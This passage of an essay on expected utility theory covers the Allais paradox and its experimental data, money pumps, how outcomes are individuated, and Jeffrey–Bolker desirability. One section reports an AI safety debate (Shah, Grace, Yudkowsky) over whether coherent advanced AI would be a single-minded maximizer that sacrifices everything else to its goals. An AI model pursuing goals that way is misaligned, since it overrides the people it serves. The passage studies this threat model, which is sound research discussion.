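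Using this notation also means assuming that the agent cares only about the final probabilities. A 50% chance of a 50% chance of staples is the same lottery as a 25% chance of staples.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. An agent's preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that

$$L \succeq M \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \sum_o L(o)\,u(o) \;\geq\; \sum_o M(o)\,u(o),$$

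where $L(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ in lottery $L$. This $u$ is much less flexible than an ordinal utility function. Another function $v$ represents the same preferences only if $v = au + b$ for some numbers $a > 0$ and $b$. We can therefore choose the zero and the unit, but the agent's preferences fix everything else, including whether one gap in utility is twice as large as another.

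*Why you must maximize expected utility*, a LessWrong post by Benja, explains independence with a bet. A correct bet on heads wins 10,000 dollars, a correct bet on tails wins 100, and a wrong bet still pays 1. There is also a 3% chance that the organiser cancels the game, in which case the bet makes no difference. If you knew that the game was on, you would bet on heads, and if you knew that it was off, you wouldn't care. So you should bet on heads even if you don't know whether the game is on.

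Continuity rules out absolute priorities. It implies that someone who prefers 50 dollars to 40 would accept some tiny risk of dying today to get 50 instead of 40. Benja notes that people make this kind of trade, absurd as it sounds, whenever they drive an extra mile to save ten dollars.

An agent can satisfy independence without continuity. Suppose it always minimizes its chance of dying and considers money only to break ties. If the possible outcomes are death, 40 dollars and 50 dollars, they are easy to number in order of preference, but the lotteries over them form a continuum that the agent ranks lexicographically, so no assignment of numbers to lotteries matches its ranking. Benja proves that when there are finitely many outcomes, some utility function still captures such an agent's top priority, so the agent prefers one lottery to another whenever its expected utility is higher. When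 two lotteries have equal expected utilities, the function doesn't determine which one the agent prefers.

### Calibrating a heap of paperclips

The theorem's proof also gives a way to measure utility. Suppose an agent is like the one in the paperclips-and-staples comment, for which a heap of either good alone is a poor substitute for both, and that having neither heap is its least preferred outcome. We assign a utility of 1 to having both heaps and 0 to having neither, and look for the utility of having only the paperclips. Let $G_p$ be the gamble that yields both heaps with probability $p$ and neither otherwise. If the agent prefers $G_{0.5}$ to the paperclips but prefers the paperclips to $G_{0.05}$, we try probabilities in between until it is indifferent between the gamble and the paperclips. If this happens at 0.1, the paperclips alone have a utility of 0.1.

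The proof that this always works has three steps.

1. A higher chance of the best outcome is always better. By independence, $G_p$ is better than nothing for any positive $p$, because it replaces some of the "nothing" with both heaps. Now take a smaller positive probability $q$. The gamble $G_q$ is a mixture of $G_p$, with weight $q/p$, and nothing. By independence again, replacing the "nothing" in this mixture with $G_p$ improves it, and the result is $G_p$ itself.
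2. There is a point of indifference. If $G_p$ is better than the paperclips, then by continuity a slightly lower $p$ is still good enough, so no probability is the lowest that beats the paperclips. Similarly, no probability is the highest that loses to them. Some probability must therefore lie between the winning and losing ones, and there the agent is indifferent. By step 1, there is only one such probability.
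3. Any lottery is equivalent to a simple gamble. The axioms imply that we can replace each outcome in a lottery with the gamble it ties with, and the agent will be indifferent to the change. What remains is a gamble between both heaps and nothing, and the chance of both heaps is the lottery's expected utility. By step 1, the agent prefers whichever lottery makes this chance higher.

For example, suppose a lottery gives the agent a 50% chance of paperclips alone, a 30% chance of both heaps and a 20% chance of nothing. Its expected utility is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.35$, so the agent would prefer a 40% chance of both heaps and otherwise nothing. The uniqueness result also follows, because on a scale where getting nothing has value $b$ and getting both heaps has value $a + b$, an outcome the agent ranks equal to $G_p$ must have value $p(a+b) + (1-p)b = ap + b$.

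An agent that only counts heaps would rank the four bundles in the same order but be indifferent at 0.5. This difference will matter when we define complements.

These numbers describe how an agent trades off chances, which may not match how strongly it feels about the outcomes. Fishburn's survey article describes someone who feels that going from 10,000 dollars to 30,000 is a bigger improvement than going from 0 to 10,000. This person may still prefer 10,000 dollars for certain to an even chance of 0 or 30,000. Utilities calibrated from that preference would rise more between 0 and 10,000 dollars than between 10,000 and 30,000.

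### The Allais choices

Avoiding risk doesn't by itself violate the axioms. Fishburn retells an example in the spirit of Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed maximizing expected utility in 1738. A merchant's ship has a 90% chance of arriving. Without insurance, he gains 10,000 dollars if it arrives and loses 50,000 if it doesn't, for an average profit of 4,000. With insurance, he gains 6,000 or loses 24,000, for an average profit of 3,000. If his utilities for these four outcomes are 2, −20, 1 and −6, in that order, his expected utility is −0.2 without insurance and 0.3 with it, so he is right to buy it.

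In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that no utilities can explain in this way. We can present them as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also choose D over C, because a 10% chance is nearly as good as an 11% chance and the prize is five times as large. For an expected-utility maximizer, choosing A over B means that

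$$u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.89\,u(100) + 0.01\,u(0).$$

Subtracting $0.89\,u(100)$ from both sides leaves

$$0.11\,u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(0).$$

Choosing D over C means that

$$0.10\,u(500) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(100) + 0.89\,u(0),$$

and subtracting $0.89\,u(0)$ gives

$$0.10\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(100).$$

The two results contradict each other for any utilities. In the table, A gives the same prize as B on tickets 12–100, and C gives the same prize as D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D.

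Allais presented the problem at a meeting on the economics of risk in 1952. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), those who violated the theory there included Paul Samuelson, Milton Friedman and Kenneth Arrow, who all later won the Nobel prize in economics.

### How often people choose this way

How well expected utility describes preferences depends heavily on the experiment. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies. A draft by Blavatskyy and colleagues lists the data for a set of 83 experiments, with 9,152 observations. One study in that set (Huck and Müller, 2012) put Allais's questions to a representative sample of the Dutch population and to students in a laboratory. The top prize was worth either about $5.7 million, which was imaginary, or about $28, which was real for some participants.

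| Participants and prizes | Number | Consistent with expected utility | A and D | B and C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch sample, large imaginary | 401 | 50.6% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Dutch sample, small imaginary | 501 | 78.8% | 15.4% | 5.8% |
| Dutch sample, small real | 524 | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Students, large imaginary | 70 | 64.3% | 28.6% | 7.1% |
| Students, small imaginary | 79 | 94.9% | 5.1% | 0% |
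| Students, small real | 74 | 91.9% | 6.8% | 1.4% |

Choosing B and C violates expected utility too, and in some experiments this reverse pattern is more common. Aurélien Baillon and colleagues ran four versions in 2016 with about 155 participants each and real prizes of at most 35 dollars. Only 3% to 6% chose A and D, while 39% to 56% chose B and C. In Allais's version, switching from A to B moves 11 percentage points of probability away from the middle prize, 10 to the top prize and 1 to winning nothing. In Baillon's versions, the split between the top prize and nothing was roughly even, and Blavatskyy and colleagues found that such a split makes the reverse pattern more likely.

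Across the whole data set, the Allais pattern was about three times as common as its reverse when the money was imaginary, and slightly less common than its reverse when the money was real. This doesn't prove that real money makes people consistent, because experiments with real money also have much smaller prizes. How the lotteries are described also matters. In a 1989 experiment by John Conlisk with imaginary prizes in the millions, 44% of 236 people showed the Allais pattern when the lotteries were in their usual form. When he split them into stages, only 11% of another 212 people showed it, though 17% showed the reverse.

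Allais also described a related problem, now called the *common ratio effect*. Many people prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so an expected-utility maximizer would choose the same way in both. Researchers have recently examined whether random error could explain the switch. If everyone prefers the sure 3,000 but 30% choose the gamble by mistake, then dividing the gap in expected utility by four would make mistakes more common, and perhaps only 55% would choose the 25% chance of 3,000. The increase in risky choices would look like a violation of expected utility even though everyone's preferences were consistent with it.

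For this reason, Christina McGranaghan and colleagues asked people in 2024 how much each lottery was worth to them, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that such valuations are also biased under common models of error. They propose counting a violation only when the majority preference switches between the paired choices, since such error pulls choices towards an even split but not past it. Of 143 earlier experiments, 41% show the common ratio effect by this test and 7% show its reverse. In the 2024 data, the effect and its reverse each occur about 10% of the time, which suggests that earlier researchers tended to pick numbers that produce the effect.

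This kind of error explains the original Allais choices poorly. The gap in expected utility between A and B equals the gap between C and D, so independent errors of the same size should produce the Allais pattern and its reverse equally often. The Allais pattern was more than twice as common as its reverse in all three Dutch groups.

### Giving up independence

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality*, a review of a book of that name by the philosopher Lara Buchak, distinguishes three responses. We can call the choices irrational, reject expected utility theory, or redescribe the outcomes so that the choices fit it. (*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) takes the last course by including what might have been in each outcome.)

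Conlisk's result gives some support to the view that the choices are mistakes, since far fewer people make them when the lotteries come in stages. But the staged version may also distract people from something they reasonably care about, such as the certainty of A. How often people make a choice doesn't determine whether it is rational.

Theories that reject independence usually give some outcomes more weight than their probability. In the *rank-dependent* model that Quiggin proposed in 1982, which the blog Healthcare Economist sets out, the weight of an outcome also depends on where it ranks in the lottery. Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* uses similar arithmetic, but as an account of what is rational. In her theory, an agent has a utility function, probabilities and a risk function $r$, which describes how much it cares about a chance of doing better. If the outcomes from worst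 to best are $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the value of a lottery is

$$u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(\text{probability of } x_i \text{ or better}\big)\,\big[u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\big].$$

The agent starts from the worst outcome, the least it can get, and adds each possible improvement. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) points out that expected utility is the special case $r(p) = p$.

Now let $r(p) = p^2$, so that the agent gives little weight to small chances of an improvement, and let the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 million francs be 0, 1 and 2. Then A's value is 1 and B's is $0.99^2 \times 1 + 0.1^2 \times 1 = 0.9901$. C's value is $0.11^2 \times 1 = 0.0121$ and D's is $0.1^2 \times 2 = 0.02$. The agent therefore prefers A to B and D to C, which are the Allais choices.

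Such an agent does have a utility function on outcomes, but the function no longer determines how it ranks lotteries. Calibration also fails. If this agent is indifferent between paperclips alone and a 10% chance of both heaps, the utility of the paperclips is $r(0.1) = 0.01$ instead of 0.1. Anyone who wants to infer utilities from its gambles needs to know $r$.

### Choices made in sequence

The main argument that rationality requires independence uses lotteries that unfold in steps. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian give an informal version in *Expected Utility Maximization*. Suppose you would rather flip a coin to save five lives than save one life for certain, and would rather flip a coin to save fifteen than save five for certain. If you take the first flip and win, you can save five for certain, but you choose the second flip instead. By your own preferences, then, you should favour a 25%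 chance of saving fifteen lives over saving one for certain. More steps of this kind lead to taking a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives. Someone who finds that conclusion unacceptable could take it as a reason to doubt the steps.

We can turn this into a money pump for the agent with $r(p) = p^2$. The agent chooses A over B, then learns whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the agent has 100 million francs for certain, worth 1. A trader offers to exchange this for a 10/11 chance of 500 million, worth $(10/11)^2 \times 2$, or about 1.65, and the agent pays a small fee to accept. If the ticket is one of the other 89, the agent keeps 100 million, as it would under B. The agent therefore ends up with B in both cases and pays a fee in the first, although it could have had B for free.

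One reply is that the agent can look ahead, foresee the swap and take B at the start, so it never pays for nothing. But it preferred A, and would pay someone to stop the trader from making the offer.

Another reply is that the agent can choose a complete plan once and stick to it. It plans to take the 100 million and refuse the swap, so it loses nothing, and it still violates independence. The drawback is that its decision then depends on the prizes for tickets it knows it didn't draw. If tickets 12–100 pay nothing, the same agent's plan is D, so when it learns that its ticket is one of the first eleven, it takes the 10/11 chance. Benja doubts that the better plan could depend on past options in this way. A defender of the Allais choices can answer that A was attractive because it guaranteed a fortune, and that this guarantee is a feature of the whole lottery. Requiring the agent to value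 each branch without regard to the others assumes independence, which the argument was supposed to prove. Buchak discusses the Allais preferences and bets that guarantee a loss again in her 2017 *Replies to Commentators*.

The argument is therefore strongest against agents that re-evaluate their options at every step and cannot commit to a plan. It gives agents that can commit much less reason to accept independence.

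### What an ordering alone provides

For choices among sure outcomes, claim 1 needs only a preference ordering, plus order-density if there are uncountably many outcomes. Debreu's theorem also applies to lotteries over finitely many outcomes, because a lottery over four bundles, for example, is a list of four probabilities. If the agent's ranking of lotteries is continuous in Debreu's sense, we can assign numbers to the lotteries that match the ranking. We also need independence if each number is to be the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that makes the Allais choices has preferences over outcomes that fit a utility function, but no expected utility function fits its preferences over lotteries of those outcomes.

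XiXiDu's worry was about agents that do maximize expected utility, and the axioms don't require such agents to treat goods as fungible. We can assign any numbers to the four bundles, and an agent that maximizes their expected value will satisfy all three axioms. Independence applies to alternative outcomes, of which only one will happen, so the staples in a bundle can still make the paperclips in the same bundle more valuable.

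## What may count as an outcome

To use a utility function, we must first decide what counts as an outcome. An example from the economist Amartya Sen shows how much this decision matters. A dinner guest can take the last apple in a fruit basket or nothing, and she takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one.

A guest who likes apples but doesn't want to be rude takes an apple from a basket of two and nothing from a basket of one. If an outcome records only what she eats, the first choice requires $u(\text{apple}) > u(\text{nothing})$ and the second requires $u(\text{nothing}) > u(\text{apple})$, so no utility function fits both. If an outcome also records whether she took the last apple, we can fit both choices by assigning 2 to an apple that leaves another behind, 1 to nothing and 0 to the last apple.

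Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that choices alone never show whether someone is consistent. We also need to know something about the person's objectives, values or norms, because a polite guest and a confused one could make the same two choices. In *When x Becomes x′*, Hudík asks when an option counts as the same after the menu changes. He finds that choice theorists have no systematic answer and rely on intuition and modelling skill.

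A longer menu can also change a choice in a way that can be explained without unusual outcomes. In an example from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon rather than steak, then switches to steak on hearing that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs. The diner takes the longer menu as a sign of a good cook, so a good steak now seems more likely. The diner still ranks a good steak above salmon and salmon above a bad steak, as before.

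### Experiences and journeys

De Blanc's *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009) argues that an agent can evaluate outcomes by any feature of possible futures, such as how many people are alive or how many of them have ice cream. Some people think that outcomes can only be the agent's own future experiences, since an agent has only the contents of its mind to decide with. De Blanc replies that the agent's calculations happen in its mind but are about possible futures.

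A commenter on the post illustrated the difference with two pills. If your dying friend swallows Pill A, he recovers, but you will always believe that he died. If you swallow Pill B, he dies, but you will believe that he recovered and enjoy imaginary conversations with him. An agent that ranks only its own experiences chooses Pill B. Most people would presumably choose Pill A, and a utility function can represent their preference if the outcomes include whether the friend is alive. This also gives XiXiDu the grounds for rejecting wireheading sought in the 2011 thread. An expected-utility maximizer can reject wireheading because it can care about something other than its own experiences.

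Another exchange under the post concerned an agent that prefers Alaska to Boston, Boston to California, and California to Alaska. No utility function over the three places fits this cycle. One commenter claimed that a utility function can still describe the agent if it wants to be in Alaska when it is in Boston, in Boston when it is in California, and in California when it is in Alaska. We can treat journeys as outcomes and give these three a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The agent will then keep travelling around the three places, gaining a utility of 1 from each journey.

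Others replied that this changes the example. They argued that preferring Alaska to Boston means choosing Alaska wherever you are, so an agent whose choice depends on its starting point never had cyclic preferences. Both sides are right about the agent they describe, but an observer who watches an agent travel from place to place can't tell whether its preferences are cyclic or depend on where it starts.

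### Regret in the Allais choices

We can treat the Allais chooser, who takes a certain 100 million francs in one choice and the riskier lottery in the other, in the same way. With lottery B, ticket 1 pays nothing, and whoever holds it has turned down a certain fortune. Let us count "nothing, after turning down a certain 100 million" as a separate outcome with utility $r$, and let the utilities of a plain 0, 100 million and 500 million be 0, 1 and 1.2. The preference for D over C fits, because $0.10 \times 1.2$ is more than $0.11 \times 1$. The preference for A over B requires

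$$1 > 0.89 + 0.10 \times 1.2 + 0.01\,r,$$

which holds whenever $r$ is below −1.

Independence no longer rules out these choices, since B and D now have different outcomes on ticket 1. But the explanation works only if regret lowers the chooser's utility by more than the difference in utility between 100 million and nothing. If 500 million had a utility of 2 instead of 1.2, $r$ would have to be below −9. The explanation wouldn't apply to a person who is little bothered by bad luck.

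The regret also has to come from giving up a *certainty*. Someone who chose D and drew ticket 1 would have won 100 million with C, so if they regretted every missed prize, they would feel the same regret after D as after B. The two choices would again contradict each other.

### Whole histories

Nothing so far limits how much detail an outcome can include. If we include everything, any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. The argument is short:

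1. Let each outcome be a complete history of the world, including everything the agent does.
2. The agent's behaviour, together with everything else that happens, produces one history. Give it a utility of 1.
3. Give every other history a utility of 0.
4. If the agent had acted differently at any point, the history would have been different and its utility would have been 0.
5. The agent therefore did what maximizes this utility function.

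The argument uses no facts about the agent, so it applies equally to a chess champion and a robot that only twitches.

Even when chance affects what an agent observes, its behavior can maximize a utility function over histories. Suppose the agent has a *policy*, a rule that gives its next action after any series of observations. We can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which all its actions follow the policy and 0 to the rest. Following the policy then guarantees a utility of 1, the maximum.

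A slightly different version gives the agent a point for every step at which it follows its policy, but the agent can then sometimes earn more by departing from the policy. Suppose a robot's policy is to twitch until its battery runs out after ten steps, which earns ten points. If it could plug itself in at step 5 and then twitch for another hundred steps, it would earn more than a hundred points. Awarding no more points after the first departure fixes this.

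Claim 1 is almost empty as a claim about behaviour, since no conduct could count against it, but it still has content as a claim about preferences. John and David's behaviour with their pizzas fits a function that gives 1 to what they did and 0 to everything else, but they still have no preference between mushroom and anchovy, and the function leaves out that gap.

Money-pump arguments also lose their force if outcomes are whole histories. The agent that paid three cents to trade its way back to bundle A ended up worse off by its own preferences only if it cared about nothing except its final bundle and its money. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* compares such an agent to an airline passenger, who may also pay to end up where she started without feeling cheated.

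Making each outcome a snapshot of the world at a single moment, with no record of how it came about, restores some content but leaves out too much. An agent that wants to keep its promises cares how the present relates to the past, and identical snapshots can follow a kept promise and a broken one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that reward functions that depend only on the current state likewise can't express preferences about how things unfold over time.

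One intermediate suggestion is to let utility depend on a series of snapshots but forbid certain reversals, so that an agent that prefers an hour in state A to an hour in state B can't prefer a longer spell in B to an equally long spell in A. This would rule out some ordinary preferences, such as preferring an hour at a party to an hour alone but a month alone to a month at a party.

### Inferring goals from coherence

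In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the argument from whole histories against a common line of reasoning about advanced AI. According to that reasoning, we can't catch a system much smarter than us in an inconsistency, because it would have noticed the mistake itself. It will therefore look like an expected-utility maximizer, and such agents are dangerous because they sacrifice everything else to their goals.

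Shah objected to the last step. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarizes his argument that coherence excludes no behaviour and therefore doesn't exclude behaviour without a goal. The twitching robot maximizes a utility function but isn't trying to achieve anything. Shah thought people were likely to build AI systems that pursue goals, but for reasons to do with how people build and use such systems, which the theorems don't cover. He later added that in a world without chance the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require little more than a transitive ranking, and that it would be strange if a catastrophe followed from transitivity alone.

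One reviewer answered that Shah had attacked the wrong claim. On this reading, the argument is that if a system already has goals, we should model it as an expected-utility maximizer. Shah accepts that conditional, but we can't infer from it whether a given system will have goals.

Katja Grace tries to fill this gap in the AI Impacts article that compares the pumped agent to an air traveller. If a system twitches because it has conflicting urges towards different results, it would get more of what it wants by organizing those urges, so it has a reason to become more goal-directed. This seems right for a system with weak or muddled goals, but it doesn't apply to a robot whose motors follow a random number generator.

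Simplicity may also link coherence to goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. A utility function that has to list the right action after every possible history may be as long as the policy, and for a complicated policy the list wouldn't fit in the physical universe. Shah himself expects a system with an explicitly written utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because such a function would have to be fairly simple. Simplicity alone doesn't make behavior goal-directed, though, since constant twitching is also very simple.

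Another objection is that Shah's construction works less well if we know what a system would do in situations that never arise. Shah agreed that expected utility would then have some content, though he didn't think this justified the inference to dangerous AI. He may have conceded too much, because a policy already covers situations that never arise, and the function that gives 1 to every history in which the agent follows its policy fits its behavior in all of them. The objection works only if we limit what the histories record.

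Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers Shah had criticized, replied in 2026 that training provides such a limit. When training grades an AI system on later results, strategies that go in circles score lower, so a preference for histories full of circular trades would not survive. He argued that the same holds for animals shaped by evolution. Another participant answered that Yudkowsky had conceded Shah's point, because the argument needs a premise that the system cares about future results, and he had supplied one from facts about training.

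The same participant described a class of teenagers with a pretend stock market who care only about making the prices show funny numbers. Their market would be full of easy profits that nobody took. Someone objected that these pupils would soon run out of money and leave the market to traders who did want profits. That is plausible, but it depends on the rule that a trader with no money can't move prices. We can't infer from coherence alone that a system cares about future results. We also need evidence about what selects or trains it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise regard expected-utility theory as only weakly informative about how AI systems will behave.

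Detailed outcomes also let us describe more useful agents than the twitching robot. Suppose a trading program gets a utility of 1 if it copies a profit-maximizer's legal trades and makes no trade whenever the profit-maximizer would break the law, and 0 otherwise. The program maximizes utility while obeying a rule about its own actions. A utility function over bank balances alone couldn't represent that rule.

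### Broome's restriction

The philosopher John Broome proposed a way to decide which details may distinguish two outcomes. His example is Maurice, who can spend his holiday at home, in Rome or in the mountains. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to home because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay home when he could have gone climbing.

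If the outcomes are just the three holidays, these preferences form a cycle. Maurice can answer that staying at home instead of seeing Rome and staying at home out of cowardice are different outcomes. Broome argues for limiting such answers roughly as follows.

1. Rationality requires transitive preferences, and this requirement must rule out something.
2. If any difference whatever can make two outcomes distinct, someone with an apparent cycle can always escape by distinguishing more outcomes, as Maurice does. The requirement then rules out no pattern of choices.
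3. Some differences must therefore not count.
4. The differences that should count are those that can justify a preference. Cowardice might be one. It is hard to see how the serial number on a train ticket could be.
5. We should therefore treat two outcomes as distinct exactly when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them.

An equivalent rule lets us distinguish outcomes however we like, but requires a rational agent to be indifferent between two outcomes unless some difference between them justifies a preference. Sen's guest satisfies both versions if avoiding rudeness is a good reason to leave an apple. The Allais chooser does too if it is reasonable to mind losing a certain fortune more than losing a slim chance of one. The traveller who circles between Alaska, Boston and California is irrational unless the journeys themselves are worth having.

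One objection to Broome's view is that it builds values into rationality. Many decision theorists agree with David Hume that we can use reason to work out how to pursue what we want, but not what to want. On their view, an agent that cares about serial numbers is odd but not irrational. If Broome is right, we can't tell whether an agent is consistent without first deciding what is worth caring about, and people disagree about that.

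Broome replies that, by premise 2, anyone who refuses to judge between good and bad distinctions is left with a transitivity requirement that no choices can violate. This is a strong reply to people who want to test rationality by observing behaviour, but we could take a middle position and distinguish outcomes by what the agent cares about. We would then ask Maurice whether he minds turning down the mountains. If he says he doesn't, yet still has cyclic preferences, he is inconsistent by his own standards. A related proposal would include in an outcome's description any plain fact that the agent's rule refers to, such as that an apple is the last one, but not a verdict, such as that taking it is rude.

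Asking the agent avoids judging its values, but it means relying on testimony as well as choices, and an agent that sincerely cares about every difference will always pass. Under Broome's rule, some agents that appear to have a utility function turn out not to have one, because their function depends on a distinction that doesn't count. So claim 1 covers every agent's behaviour, or only some agents' behaviour, depending on which distinctions we allow. (Redescribing the goods can likewise make a utility function additive.)

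### Choices that nobody could face

Broome noticed another problem with detailed descriptions. Once we split staying at home into two outcomes, Maurice's ranking from best to worst is home after turning down Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home after turning down mountaineering. The ranking is transitive, but it places home after turning down Rome above mountaineering, and nobody could offer Maurice a choice between just those two, because if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he would have turned down mountaineering.

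Maurice can still say which he would prefer. He might wish that the mountains had never been an option, so that he could stay at home with a clear conscience. But no choice could confirm this preference, and a complete ranking needs many such comparisons.

Lotteries make the problem worse. Suppose we explain the Allais choices by making certainty part of the prize, so that A's outcome is "100 million, guaranteed". The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that the agent ranks every lottery over its outcomes, including a coin flip between "100 million, guaranteed" and nothing. But a prize that depends on a coin flip isn't guaranteed, so this lottery is contradictory.

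Leonard Savage's version of the theory, which attaches outcomes to possible states of the world, has the same problem. It requires the agent to rank an act that has the same outcome in every state, even when the outcome is "staying dry because it didn't rain" and it rains in one of the states. If we exclude such impossible combinations, the standard proofs no longer apply, because they use those combinations to measure utilities.

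### Utilities for propositions

In the 1960s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory that doesn't need these combinations. The agent ranks *propositions*, which are statements that may be true or false, and the ranking leaves out any proposition that can't be true. Each of the others has a probability $P$ and a desirability $V$, which measures how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. If $X$ and $Y$ can't both be true, then

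$$V(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)\,V(X) + P(Y)\,V(Y)}{P(X) + P(Y)}.$$

"Lots of paperclips" is a proposition, so it can have a desirability even though it is not a complete outcome. Suppose that heaps of paperclips and staples together have a desirability of 1 and paperclips alone 0.1, and that the agent gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. The desirability of "lots of paperclips" is then $(0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.1)/0.5 = 0.64$. If the agent hears that the staple factory has burned down and changes the probabilities to 0.05 and 0.45, the desirability falls to 0.19. The agent's tastes haven't changed, but paperclips have become worse news because staples are less likely to come with them.

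The theory keeps the arithmetic of expected utility and can handle goods that are worth much more together than apart. It also makes sense of Maurice's strange comparisons by treating them as questions about which piece of news he would prefer to hear. It doesn't need complete histories. In Bolker's version, we can always divide a proposition into more specific ones, so there is no most detailed description to assign a utility to.

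It gives up the tight link between preferences and numbers. Suppose an agent is sure to get either both heaps, with a desirability of 1, or nothing, with a desirability of 0, and thinks the two equally likely. If we multiply the probability of every proposition that implies getting both heaps by 1.5, and of every proposition that implies getting nothing by 0.5, the probability of both heaps rises to 0.75. When we recalculate the desirabilities of all the mixed propositions, their order stays the same. We therefore can't tell from the agent's preferences whether it thinks the chance of both heaps is 50% or 75%. Preferences fix the probabilities only when desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

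Critics also object to using $V$ to choose between actions, because an action can be good news without causing anything good. The theory still requires a complete ranking, now of propositions. The theory also doesn't block the argument from whole histories, since we can define a proposition's desirability as the probability, given that proposition, that the agent follows its policy.

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, argued for the Jeffrey–Bolker approach in 2020. He thought that an agent should be able to directly value propositions about the things it cares about, such as people or paperclips. He opposed the view that a utility function must compute a number from a complete physical description of the universe. An agent with such a function would have to redefine its values whenever it learned new physics, even if it didn't care about particles.

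His other objection was that some reasonable-looking utility functions can't be computed. Suppose that utility is 1 if someone ever presses a certain button and 0 if nobody ever does. Someone might always press it later, so no finite amount of observation can establish that the utility is 0. But an agent may still be able to calculate the desirability of the propositions it needs. Let the probability that nobody ever presses the button be 1/2, and let the probability that the first press comes on day $n$ be $1/2^{n+1}$. If nobody has pressed it by the end of day $n$, the desirability of the situation is the probability that someone eventually will, which is $1/(2^n + 1)$, or 1/9 after three days.

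In her review of Demski's essay, Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the mathematics of rational agents, agreed that changes in physics pose a real problem but thought that Jeffrey and Bolker offer only a hint of a solution. Demski would still have to say what language the propositions are in and how observations change their desirabilities, and then prove that the resulting agent behaves well. She also thought their approach was unnecessary, because a utility function can use the agent's own everyday concepts, and the agent can learn physics as a more detailed account of how the things it cares about behave.

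To answer the point about computation, Kosoy changed the probabilities in the button example. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random and presses the button on day $n$ if the program stops after exactly $n$ steps. We can calculate the probability of a press on any given day, but the probability that someone ever presses the button is the probability that a random program eventually stops, which no algorithm can compute. So propositions don't always make the computation possible. Functions like this can also leave an agent with no best policy. Suppose a press is worth slightly more each day the agent waits, but never pressing is worth nothing. Then waiting one more day is always better than pressing now, but waiting forever is the worst plan.

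Demski replied that he wanted to cover every kind of preference that doesn't expose an agent to exploitation, to avoid ruling out some that humans have. When no policy is best, he would settle for one with bounded losses. Kosoy found discontinuous utility functions of this kind strange and poorly motivated, and preferred to understand the computable ones first.

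## Complementary goods: things worth more together

The paperclips-and-staples comment assigns a utility of 0 to either heap alone and 1 to both, but it gives no value for having neither, so we can't tell whether the goods are worth more together. A value of −1 for neither would make the utility additive, while a value of 0 would mean that each good is useful only alongside the other. With a value of −2, a heap would add 2 by itself but only 1 alongside the other, so having one good would make the other less useful.

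To claim that two goods are worth more together, we therefore have to compare two differences, which takes four outcomes. Call the result the *interaction* between the goods:

$$I = u(\text{both}) + u(\text{neither}) - u(\text{paperclips only}) - u(\text{staples only})$$

In the three cases above, $I$ is 0, 1 and −1. The formula includes the utility of having neither heap because, without it, comparing the utility of having both with the sum of the two heaps' separate utilities would give an answer that depends on where the scale starts. If we add 10 to every utility in the second case, having both is worth 11 and the separate heaps total 20, although nothing about the agent has changed. $I$ stays the same because we add 10 twice and subtract it twice.

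### What a ranking of four outcomes can settle

For ordinal utilities, the size of $I$ is meaningless, but its sign is sometimes meaningful. Beveridge and Calaway (2020), in *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters*, describe a shopper who most prefers burgers with buns, then burgers alone, then nothing, then buns alone. Because the shopper prefers both to burgers alone, and neither to buns alone, the utilities of "both" and "neither" add up to more than those of "burgers alone" and "buns alone" in every utility function that fits the ranking. $I$ is therefore always positive.

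The same reasoning works for an agent who finds either heap alone no better than nothing but prefers having both. The sign can also be negative in every utility function that represents a ranking. *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable* (Chambers and Echenique, 2006) gives an example in which either good alone is as good as both, and having neither is worst. Someone with one stack of papers to fasten might rank a paperclip and a staple this way.

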